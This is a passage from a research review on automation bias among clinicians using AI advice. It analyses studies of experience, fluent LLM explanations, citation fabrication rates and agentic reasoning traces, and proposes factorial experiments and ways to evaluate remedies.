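Even the two rates may not be comparable, because they may cover cases of different difficulty. Suppose the novices' 50 right answers are all on easy cases, which the experts also get right. The experts might switch on five of those and on 16 of the 35 harder cases that only they get right. The experts' harmful switch rate on the easy cases is then 10%, against 40% for the novices, so the experts' overall rate of 25% understates their advantage. Comparing the groups case by case would reveal this.

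With these numbers, a simple 95% interval for the difference between the two rates runs from about −1 to 32 percentage points. A study needs many more than 100 wrong-advice decisions per group to show that experts switch less.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

The best-known results broken down by experience come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next about a breast finding. The supposed AI gave ten correct suggestions as a warm-up, then suggested the wrong category for 12 of the next 40 mammograms.

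| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first column shows the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the paper, confirms. The study didn't measure their normal accuracy because nobody read the mammograms without AI. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

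Without a measure of unaided accuracy, it is hard to tell how much experience protected anyone. If right suggestions gave no help, the first column equals unaided accuracy, and with wrong suggestions the inexperienced readers lost 75% of their right answers and the very experienced ones 45%. But the inexperienced readers had only five months' experience of mammography on average, and they may have reached 80% mainly because the AI gave them the answer. If they would have scored 36% alone, they too lost 45% of their right answers, and experience made no difference to the share lost.

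Nobody knows whether 36% is realistic, but unaided skill does differ with seniority in other mammography research. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a Singapore study, consultants working alone found 68.5% of cancers and junior residents found 56.9%.

The gap in the second column is unlikely to be due to which radiologists happened to take part. Based on the variation between readers, the 95% intervals for accuracy when the AI's suggestion was wrong are about 10% to 29% for the inexperienced group and 34% to 57% for the very experienced group. The main uncertainty is what caused the gap.

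Dratsch and colleagues also calculated a "degree of bias" score. When the AI suggested too high a category, it averaged 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. This is better evidence that experience protects, but it covers only suggestions that were too high, which can lead to unnecessary tests. Experience may protect less well against suggestions that are too low, which can lead a radiologist to miss a cancer.

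Diagnostic Imaging reports that inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2. Readers who believe this have good reason to defer to the AI, so telling them how accurate it actually is may be more useful than warning them against trusting machines.

RSNA gives the "very experienced" group's average experience as more than 15 years, while Diagnostic Imaging gives 129.6 months, or just under 11 years, of mammography. The first figure may include other radiology. If so, these radiologists had both more seniority and more practice at the task, and the experiment can't show which helped them.

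### False alarms on brain scans

Unlike the mammogram study, a later experiment had a baseline of readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain. Each radiologist read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. In half of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm.

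The table covers the 10 false alarms, each of which three readers per group assessed.

| Readers | "Certainly not present", without AI | "Certainly not present", with AI | Follow-up MRI recommended, without AI | Follow-up MRI recommended, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 8 | 6 |

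The three groups were almost equally accurate without AI, so starting accuracy can't explain why they diverged with it. This is the strongest evidence here that experience protects against false alarms. All three groups also read faster with the software, so the very experienced readers saved time without becoming more suspicious of harmless findings.

The size of the effect is much less certain, because each group had only three people. Even if none of the very experienced readers' 19 confident ratings had changed, a simple 95% interval for their switch rate would extend to about 18%. Seniority and task skill also rose together. The inexperienced readers were residents with a year or less in radiology, and the very experienced ones were certified neuroradiologists with 8 to 18 years.

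Many of the inexperienced readers' changes may have been losses of confidence rather than wrong diagnoses, since a reader who moved from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" still gave the right answer. The share of aneurysm-free patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, but this drop could be due to chance. The extra MRI scans would still have burdened patients. Some of those scans may not reflect belief in the AI, because two radiologists said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up its findings even when they doubted them.

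Kim and colleagues chose the scans to test false alarms, so we can learn little from their results about omission errors. Many readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and they weren't very worried about what it might have overlooked. Experts could share that assumption. To test whether their experience protects them, an experiment would have to include aneurysms that the AI missed.

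### Trainees and autism referrals

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) seems to show an even sharper contrast. The study tested software that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's medical notes and suggests whether the child meets the diagnostic criteria. Twenty-one clinicians each read four real cases, two of them with the software, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. When the software was wrong, clinicians who had completed their medical training were right 67% of the time, and those who had not were never right.

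These percentages come from ten decisions. The fully trained clinicians got four of six right, and the trainees got none of four. Even if the decisions were independent, a difference at least this large would arise about 8% of the time if training had no effect.

The paper reports a statistically significant interaction (P = .031), but that test also includes the cases where the suggestion was right. In those cases, the fully trained clinicians did slightly worse, getting nine of 16 right compared with 11 for the trainees. Leroy and colleagues conclude that expertise suppresses automation bias but makes clinicians rely too much on their own judgement. A difference of two decisions is too small to support the second claim.

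One of the two cases with wrong suggestions also contained a mistake. The researchers accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested that the child did not. Neither of the two fully trained clinicians who read this case without the software got it right, but two of the four who saw the software's wrong suggestion did. The wrong suggestion is unlikely to have helped them, so the difference is a sign of how much chance can affect results in such small groups.

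The study is more useful as a warning against treating seniority as skill. Without the software, fully trained clinicians made the right decision 68% of the time and trainees 65%, so completing medical training seems to have added little skill at this task. Fully trained clinicians were more confident, however, averaging 1.45 without the software on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.70 for trainees. If they really were harder to mislead, confidence may explain it better than skill, and confident clinicians may also reject correct advice.

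In the Swedish ear infection study, even the most experienced physicians gave up nearly half of their right answers. Leroy and colleagues cite a wound-diagnosis study in which certified training and physician-level experience reduced agreement with wrong AI advice but did not eliminate it. Experience therefore plausibly gives clinicians some protection against wrong advice, but is unlikely to protect them fully.

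### Who gains from right advice

Less experienced clinicians may also benefit most from AI advice. In the aneurysm experiment, inexperienced readers found 69% of aneurysms without the software and 100% with it. The other two groups already found at least 94% and hardly changed. In the Singapore study, AI raised sensitivity by 4.7 percentage points among junior residents and 8.7 among senior residents. The gain among consultants was two points and could have been due to chance.

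Without AI, the senior residents found slightly fewer cancers than the juniors (55.4% against 56.9%), despite their extra years of training. They also gained more from the AI, so its benefit did not shrink steadily with seniority.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, also suggests that residents and non-specialists may benefit from AI but are more likely to accept its output uncritically. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues much the same about junior doctors, but its evidence for the risk is the mammogram experiment by Dratsch's group, so it isn't independent confirmation.

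A test of experience should include cases where the AI's advice is right and report the helpful switch rate for each experience group. Otherwise, a hospital might withdraw a tool from the people it helps most. Comparing *d′* and *c* between the groups would also show whether experts are better at recognising wrong advice or just less willing to accept any advice.

With some tools, experience can also change how often the advice is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an ultrasound experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The AI can only analyse the images the operator captures. A test that gives everyone the same stored images and the same planted errors would miss this effect.

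### Learning from time with the tool

Clinicians might learn to spot a tool's errors by seeing what happens to their patients. The drug study in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with a made-up disease, decided whether to give each one the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The AI classified patients as having high or low sensitivity to the drug, but these labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either group in the second.

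At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Effective drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
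| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

After 60 outcomes, physicians still rated the drug about 20 points higher for patients the AI had classified as "high sensitivity" than for those it had classified as "low sensitivity". When the drug worked, trusting the classification also led to about five fewer recoveries per physician, because each physician treated about ten fewer "low sensitivity" patients than "high sensitivity" ones, and treatment raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points.

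Because of their trust, physicians also saw less of the evidence that could have corrected it. To find out whether a drug works, a physician has to see what happens without it. With the useless drug, physicians left only six or seven "high sensitivity" patients untreated on average, so they mostly saw patients in this group take the drug and recover. Similarly, doctors on a ward who investigate only the patients an AI flags may never find out about the ones it missed.

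The gap between the ratings for the two groups of patients is better evidence of automation bias than the high ratings for the useless drug, because only the classification differed between the groups. The high ratings alone are not evidence of the bias, since people tend to overrate ineffective treatments when most patients recover anyway, and no group of physicians worked without a classification.

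It is harder to say how much of that gap was unreasonable. With the effective drug, an average physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. In samples that small, recovery rates could easily differ by more than 20 percentage points by chance, so the outcomes one physician saw didn't rule out a real difference between the groups. The researchers accept that deferring to the AI may have been appropriate when physicians knew nothing about the disease, but argue that the ratings should have followed the evidence more closely.

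Because the disease was made up, the physicians had little relevant skill, so the only experience left to test was their seniority and a short period with the tool. They had practised for an average of 13 years in the first experiment and 11 in the second. The paper reports no analysis by years in practice, so we can't tell whether senior physicians learned faster. But members of the public had shown the same pattern in the researchers' earlier experiments, so medical seniority gave no obvious protection. Those experiments didn't present the classification as AI-based, so the effect may not depend on advice coming from a machine.

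Physicians in these experiments had to infer the AI's errors from patients' outcomes. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) made learning much easier by telling participants after every case whether the AI had been right. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 recommendations, 11 of them wrong. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones.

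Trust fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale from the first case to the last, and only in one of the two sets of cases. This suggests that feedback did little to change trust, even though the AI was wrong more often than it was right. The evidence about behaviour is weaker because the 50% is an average over the whole sequence, so it would not show whether acceptance fell towards the end. The cases also came in a fixed order within each set, so a change over time could reflect harder or easier cases instead of learning.

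A better test would randomly assign clinicians to use the tool for a short or long period and tell half of each group when the tool had been wrong. Everyone would then judge the same new cases, some with errors planted in the tool's advice. Random assignment matters because clinicians who already trust a tool probably choose to use it more, so a difference between existing and new users could reflect that trust rather than the effect of experience. General training about AI is not a substitute for experience with the tool, and physicians in Qazi's trial who had 20 hours of such training still did worse when the advice contained planted errors.

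The researchers should also test clinicians without the tool before and after the period of use, because using it may weaken their skill at the task. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become bowel cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the decline. If AI did cause it, clinicians could become more familiar with a tool's errors while becoming less able to find the right answer without it.

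## Testing the effect of fluent text, citations and agentic steps

Two AI systems can recommend the same wrong drug but mislead different numbers of clinicians if one displays only the drug's name and the other adds a polished explanation, four references and a list of the records it searched. A harmful switch rate measured with one system may therefore not apply to the other, even if both are wrong equally often.

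Fluent text, citations and visible agentic steps could each increase automation bias. Clinicians may take fluent text as a sign of competence, because a person who explains a case well usually understands it. They may assume that a claim with a citation is true and never open the reference. A list of steps may look careful even when one step used the wrong test result. These features could also reduce automation bias, because it is easier to find fault with a stated reason than with a bare answer, and clinicians can check a reference or a list of steps.

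### Fluent text

In *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI*, Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026) describe how fluent answers might mislead clinicians. Clinicians who feel unsure about a case tend to look more closely or ask for help. A confidently worded answer can remove that feeling while the case is still uncertain, and an LLM rarely challenges the clinician's reasoning as a colleague might. Good sources don't prevent this, because an answer that cites them can still omit how uncertain the diagnosis is or what else it could be. The paper argues for these claims rather than testing them experimentally.

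Sánchez also thinks it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no direct test of this among the studies in the review. Such a test may still exist, because the review did not accept preprints as primary evidence and Sánchez, its only author, chose the sources selectively.

A direct test of fluency would give clinicians the same recommendation and reasons in better and worse prose. Comparing LLM text with a heat map or a bare answer does not isolate the effect of fluency, because the text also contains reasons that the alternatives lack, and those reasons could explain a difference in the results.

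Clinicians may also read too little of the text for its style to matter. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, asked 12 US clinicians to think aloud while they worked through complex hospital cases with an LLM available. In 86% of encounters, the clinicians used it to look up facts such as doses rather than to reason about the case. One had already settled on an antibiotic plan and asked only how to dose vancomycin in kidney disease. The answer ran to several paragraphs, but the clinician stopped reading at the dose and ignored the rationale and the alternative treatments. A clinician who reads this way is unlikely to be persuaded by a fluent argument or helped by a warning in the last paragraph.

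### Explanations and wrong advice

There is more evidence on explanations in general. People usually hope that a clinician who sees why an AI reached its answer will notice when the reason is bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with clinicians in 13 US states, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's breathing failure. Some of the AI predictions came from a model the researchers had made systematically biased, and some came with an image-based explanation.

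Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives their accuracy with it.

| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Systematically biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Adding explanations raised it by only about two points, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment predates today's LLM tools, and its explanations contained no fluent argument.

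Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested LLM explanations in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In their first experiment, 623 members of the public each classified 12 photographs of skin as showing melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence level. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that mattered most to the prediction, some saw similar images with the same label, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images.

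| Shown with the AI's prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The LLM explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. On these figures, adding an explanation to the prediction helps laypeople overall if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time (6.5/11.3). This AI was right 83% of the time, so people with LLM explanations improved the most overall, although they were also misled the most when it was wrong.

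One result comes close to a test of fluency. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated poor, laypeople did about 12 points better with LLM text than with a heat map, apparently because well-written text was convincing even when its content was poor. Zewe's MIT News article on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that laypeople found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. However, even poor text may contain more useful information than a poor heat map, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the LLM may have produced a confident tone.

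### Why physicians seemed immune

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph of a skin condition. Wrong AI suggestions barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any of the four formats. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study published by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know. Less experienced users may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

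This result seems to conflict with the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, possibly because Xu's experiment was too small to detect a similar proportional loss of accuracy. In Jabbour's experiment, a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from 73%, a loss of about 15% of their right answers. Without AI, the first diagnosis of Xu's physicians was right only 11.5% of the time, so the same proportional loss would lower their accuracy by less than two points, which the experiment could easily have missed.

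Both sets of results can therefore be correct. Wrong predictions can mislead clinicians who would otherwise have been right, and image-based explanations do little to prevent this. Heat maps also made little difference to the laypeople's losses. LLM text made wrong predictions more harmful to laypeople, but whether it does the same to physicians is unknown, because their task left almost no room for harm.

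The physicians also seem to have rejected a lot of good advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right in about 79% of cases. Many probably listed the AI's diagnosis second or third, since the right answer was among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time. A physician who is reluctant to put any AI suggestion first will rarely put a wrong one first, so her resistance to wrong advice doesn't show that she recognised it as wrong.

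Xu and colleagues tried to deal with the difference in difficulty by giving 320 medical students the physicians' task. The share of "deferential" participants, those who got no case right when the AI was wrong, was about seven percentage points higher among the students (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0). This measure of deference is questionable on such a hard task. Someone who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has about a 74% chance of missing all two or three cases with wrong advice, and so of being counted as deferential. At 5% accuracy, the chance is 88%. Students could therefore appear more deferential just because they know less dermatology.

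Columbia DBMI also stresses that the share of physicians who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer with an LLM explanation before giving their own than when they answered first. This fits what Fogliato and colleagues found among veterinary radiologists, but it is weak evidence on its own. If the 153 physicians were spread evenly over the eight combinations of format and order, each group had about 19 people, and the difference is three or four physicians.

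The evidence that physicians do best without any explanation is no stronger. Zewe reports that they performed best with only a prediction. The gain from AI was about eight points smaller with LLM text, but the 95% interval runs from 21 points smaller to four points larger.

Other research has found that explanations help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations made clinicians more confident and more trusting without a statistically significant gain in accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), a later eye-tracking study with 76 participants, found that explanations improved accuracy over predictions alone, and that the gain did not depend on experience. Both results are averages over all the advice, so they don't show that explanations help clinicians catch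 errors. An explanation that persuades people to accept everything will raise average accuracy if the AI is accurate enough, as it did for Xu's laypeople.

### Whether the sources exist and support the claim

An LLM can cite a source that doesn't exist or a real source that doesn't support its claim, and clinicians need different checks to notice each error. Suppose an LLM's answer states that a drug halves the risk of stroke in patients over 80 and cites a trial. A quick search will usually expose a fabricated trial, but if the trial is real and included nobody over 70, the clinician has to read the paper to find the problem. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review about information for patients, makes the same distinction and warns that both kinds of error can create a "false sense of legitimacy".

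Recent studies have mostly counted fabricated sources. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) turned 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines into questions and asked ChatGPT-5 to answer them with references. ChatGPT-5 could search the web, but the researchers didn't record when it did. Five medical students each ran all the questions and checked the references in the answers they received.

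| ChatGPT-5 citations | Result |
|---|---|
| References generated | 2,736 |
| Fabricated | 195 (7.1%) |
| All seven bibliographic details right | 1,350 (49.3%) |
| Answers with every reference fully right | 28 of 350 (8.0%) |

The 7.1% may be slightly too high, because the definition of "fabricated" also covered real studies missing from PubMed, the main index of medical research. Many of the references outside the 49.3% probably still lead to a real paper, because a wrong page number counted against a reference as much as a wrong title did.

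Because Bernstein and colleagues did not test whether the cited papers supported the answers, they call 49.3% an upper bound on how reliable the citations are. The upper bound is closer to 93%, the share of references that were not fabricated, because a reference with a wrong page number can still lead to a paper that supports the claim. The true figure could be far below 93%.

Fabrication was more common when LLMs had to work from memory. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked three LLMs for references on the intensive care of brain conditions, with web search turned off. Of 300 references, 28.3% were fabricated. The rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4, so a hospital can't apply one model's fabrication rate to another. The gap between this study and the orthopaedic one doesn't measure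 the benefit of web search, because the models, topics and definitions also differed.

In the same study, just over half of the 85 fabricated references lacked an identifier, such as a PubMed number, but so did 26% of the others, so a missing identifier is a weak warning. Looking up an identifier is a much better check, because about 39 fabricated references had one and only three of those identifiers resolved correctly.

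Opening a link to confirm that a cited paper exists doesn't show whether the LLM reported it correctly. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes LLM drafts of updates to a lymphoma guideline. GPT invented 12 studies and extracted the wrong data from studies in 15 instances. In its drafts, 16 of 26 specific trial results were accurate, compared with 20 of 23 in Gemini's. Both models also overstated the evidence, often describing modest treatment effects as "practice-changing".

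A benchmark for clinical tools should report the share of references that exist and, among those, the share that support the sentence they are attached to. Specialists should judge support without knowing which system wrote the answer. Their rating scale should include partial support, because a cited trial may show that a drug works, but not in patients like the one being treated.

### Whether readers check citations

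The clearest experiment on the presence of citations involved the general public. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 online participants ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice. They cut each answer to at most three sentences and randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others saw citations drawn at random from earlier participants' questions. The researchers added the citations after ChatGPT had written the answer, so the citations couldn't affect its wording.

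Ding and colleagues report that people rated answers with citations as more trustworthy, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a much larger study, ran a randomised experiment on a sample representative of the US population and also found that links and citations increased trust, even when they were incorrect or fabricated.

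Ding's participants checked citations with the mouse on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). This may overstate how often they read the sources, because hovering over a citation counted as a check even though it displayed the web address without opening the page. About 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one, so most of those who checked did so only occasionally.

Occasional reference checks offer limited protection. If an answer has eight references and one is fabricated, a clinician who opens one at random has a one-in-eight chance of picking the fabricated one. Otherwise she will find a real paper and may trust the whole list more. She would do better to open the reference for the claim her decision depends on.

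The number of clicks is also a poor measure of scrutiny. In Ding's experiment, people who checked a citation trusted the answer less, which suggests that doubt led them to check or that checking created doubt. But *Human Trust in AI Search* reports that people with more trust in generative AI clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results. People may click to check an answer or just to read further. To distinguish these, researchers need to record how long people spend on the source and whether they change their answer afterwards.

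These experiments measured trust in answers to ordinary questions, not whether a citation made anyone accept a wrong recommendation. Clinicians have more reason to check answers and more knowledge to do it with, but less time. Rahdari and colleagues cite earlier work on clinical decision support in which an LLM improved perceived trust, particularly when its answers included citations. Their own participants tended to stop at the first useful fact, which suggests that many references go unopened, but the researchers did not count how often clinicians opened them.

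### Visible steps in agentic AI

An agentic system can display the searches, calculations and records behind its answer, giving a clinician far more to inspect than a reference list does. There is little research on whether clinicians use this information well. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 557 studies and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old datasets and small expert assessments. Researchers assessed accuracy more consistently than they assessed whether people could trace an answer back to its evidence.

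In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan and colleagues studied physicians' reactions directly. They gave three systems 315 cases with images, drawn from sources such as licensing exams and textbooks. The systems were OpenAI's o3 with tools such as literature search, image analysis and clinical calculators; o3 without tools; and GPT-4o, an older model that answered without displaying any reasoning. Three physicians then split the cases at random and judged the output.

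In one case, a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma had a very fast heartbeat. The system without tools recommended adenosine, the standard treatment. The agentic system first reached the same answer, then took her asthma into account, searched for guidance, found that adenosine could dangerously narrow her airways, and recommended verapamil instead. A physician who read these steps would know why the usual drug was wrong for this patient.

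The physicians preferred the agentic system's reasoning in 265 cases (84%). The most common reason was that the system had cited literature or guidelines (119 cases), followed by pointing to the relevant part of an image (69) and correcting itself (66). In the other 50 cases, the most common complaint was circular reasoning and overthinking (21), followed by misapplied evidence (15). Extra steps therefore don't always make a system seem more diligent, and a long, repetitive trace can put physicians off.

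The researchers had the physicians rank the three systems' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. They counted ranking a wrong answer first as over-reliance.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (approximate) | 205 | 245 |
| Wrong answers ranked first | 49 (23.9%) | 67 (27.4%) |
| All answers ranked first | 154 | 101 |
| Share of first-ranked answers that were wrong | 32% | 66% |

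The paper gives the percentages and the number of wrong answers ranked first, which imply totals of about 205 and 245. The 3.5-percentage-point difference between the systems is small. Even if all the rankings were independent, a simple 95% interval would run from about 5 points in favour of the system without tools to 12 points in favour of the agentic one. The paper's significant result (P < 0.001) combines over-reliance with algorithm aversion, so it doesn't establish a difference in over-reliance.

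The method also makes the aversion figures hard to interpret. The researchers counted a correct answer as aversion if the physician ranked it second or third. When both versions of o3 were right, only one could rank first, so the other counted as aversion even if the physician thought it excellent. This probably explains much of the gap between 52.9% aversion for o3 without tools and 4.6% for o3 with them.

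Forced ranking causes a similar problem in measuring over-reliance. When all three answers are wrong, the physician still has to rank one first, so a physician who would have rejected all three is recorded as over-relying on the least bad one. This could have happened often, because the agentic system was wrong in about 65% of cases and the version without tools in about 78%.

The 23.9% is not a harmful switch rate. The physicians didn't record their own diagnoses, so we can't tell whether a wrong answer led them away from a right one. They said which output they would be willing to adopt, but they weren't treating a patient, had no chart to consult and faced no consequences. Each system could give up to five answers, and another LLM marked the output as correct if it included the right one. A physician might therefore have preferred a "correct" output because of one of its other answers.

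Three physicians are also too few to represent physicians in general. Each judged about 68 of the agentic system's wrong answers, for a total of 205 judgements. If the intraclass correlation were 0.1, as in the invented comparison of AI and colleagues, those judgements would carry about as much information as 27 independent ones.

This study's design can't isolate the effect of visible steps, because the tools also changed the answers. The agentic system was right in about 110 cases and the version without tools in about 70, so physicians may have preferred the agentic system because its answers were better. To isolate the effect, researchers need to keep the answer the same and change only what appears around it.

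### Varying each feature separately

A factorial experiment can test the effects of these features by combining every version of one with every version of the others. With plain or fluent text, citations or none, and visible agentic steps or none, each piece of advice has eight versions, all containing the same wrong recommendation.

The earlier blood thinner example would make a suitable case. The patient's kidney function has recently fallen, so he needs a reduced dose. The latest test result is in his chart, but all eight versions of the AI advice recommend the full dose. Each clinician records a dose before seeing one version, and the researchers compare harmful switch rates across versions.

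Writing the versions takes care:

- The plain and fluent texts should contain the same facts and reasons, be about equally long and express the same certainty. The plain one can use stiff, disconnected sentences but no spelling mistakes, which could signal carelessness. Other clinicians should confirm beforehand that the two texts differ in how well they read and not in what they claim.
- The citations should look relevant. Since the recommendation is wrong, no source can properly support it for this patient. A random half of the citations can be fabricated, and the other half can lead to a real guideline that recommends the full dose only for people with healthy kidneys. This would show whether clinicians catch one kind of bad source more often than the other.
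- The steps should be ones an agent could plausibly take, such as opening the blood results, finding the guideline and calculating the dose. In half of the cases, the steps should expose the error, for example by displaying the old date of the kidney result. In the other half, they should look sound, with the error lying in a record that the system never opened.

The last choice matters because visible steps can reassure a clinician or alert her to an error. Suppose steps raised the harmful switch rate by six percentage points when they looked sound and lowered it by ten when they exposed the error. The average would be a two-point reduction, and a researcher who saw only that average would conclude that the steps had little effect.

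The next table contains invented harmful switch rates for such an experiment.

| Text and citations (invented) | No visible steps | Visible steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no citations | 14% | 12% |
| Plain, with citations | 20% | 18% |
| Fluent, no citations | 16% | 14% |
| Fluent, with citations | 30% | 28% |

The researchers find the effect of citations by comparing the average rate for the four versions that have them (24%) with the average for the four that don't (14%). Citations therefore raise the rate by ten points. The same method gives a six-point increase for fluent text and a two-point reduction for visible steps.

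These averages don't show how the features interact. Citations add 6 points to plain text but 14 to fluent text, so a hospital that tested citations only in plain text would underestimate their effect in real LLM answers, which are nearly always fluent.

The experiment also needs cases where the recommendation is right and the cited sources support it. Suppose clinicians make helpful switches 70% of the time with citations and 56% without. Sensitivity, *d′*, is 1.23 in both conditions, while the criterion, *c*, falls from 0.46 without citations to 0.09 with them. In this example, citations make clinicians more willing to accept any advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. If clinicians were reading the sources, *d′* should be higher with citations, because the sources support only the right recommendations.

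The software should record which sources, steps and parts of the chart each clinician opened, and for how long. These records would distinguish the weak form of automation bias from the strong form and help show whether clinicians read the text at all.

It is better to give each clinician the same version throughout, so that changes between cases don't reveal what the study is about. Every comparison of a single feature uses all the participants, half on each side. The 110 or so clinicians needed for the earlier comparison of AI with a colleague would therefore also be enough for these eight versions, with about 14 clinicians per version.

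As with the comparison of senior and junior clinicians, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size. Researchers running a smaller study should choose their main comparison in advance and treat any interaction they find as a reason to run another experiment.

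## Reducing the bias and checking that the remedy worked

A remedy for automation bias has to prevent more harmful switches than helpful ones. It also has to make final answers more accurate when the AI's error rate is close to what it is in real use.

### What a remedy has to achieve

In the earlier hypothetical example, the clinicians were right 80% of the time on their own, with a harmful switch rate of 23% and a helpful switch rate of 60%. Suppose researchers try two remedies on them.

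| Invented example | Harmful switch rate | Helpful switch rate | Accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 23% | 60% | 76.8% | 89.0% |
| Remedy A | 12% | 40% | 79.2% | 86.2% |
| Remedy B | 15% | 58% | 79.8% | 89.2% |

Both remedies look good in a test where half the advice is wrong. But with the more accurate AI, Remedy A lowers accuracy by nearly three points, because clinicians reject correct advice they used to accept. Their *d′* falls slightly, from 0.99 to 0.92, so they have become more suspicious of advice without getting better at judging it. Remedy B raises *d′* to 1.24.

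The effect of losing helpful switches depends on the AI's accuracy. In 1,000 decisions with the 90% AI, clinicians have 80 opportunities for a harmful switch and 180 for a helpful one. A remedy that lowers the helpful switch rate by one percentage point must lower the harmful switch rate by 2.25 points to keep the number of correct decisions the same. With the 50% AI, the opportunities are 400 and 100, so lowering the harmful switch rate by 0.25 points is enough. Researchers should therefore reweight the results of a test with planted errors to the AI's real error rate before they recommend the remedy.

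These sums treat all errors as equally serious. Missing pneumonia is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so a paper should also report which kinds of error the remedy prevents and which it adds.

### Traffic lights beside the advice

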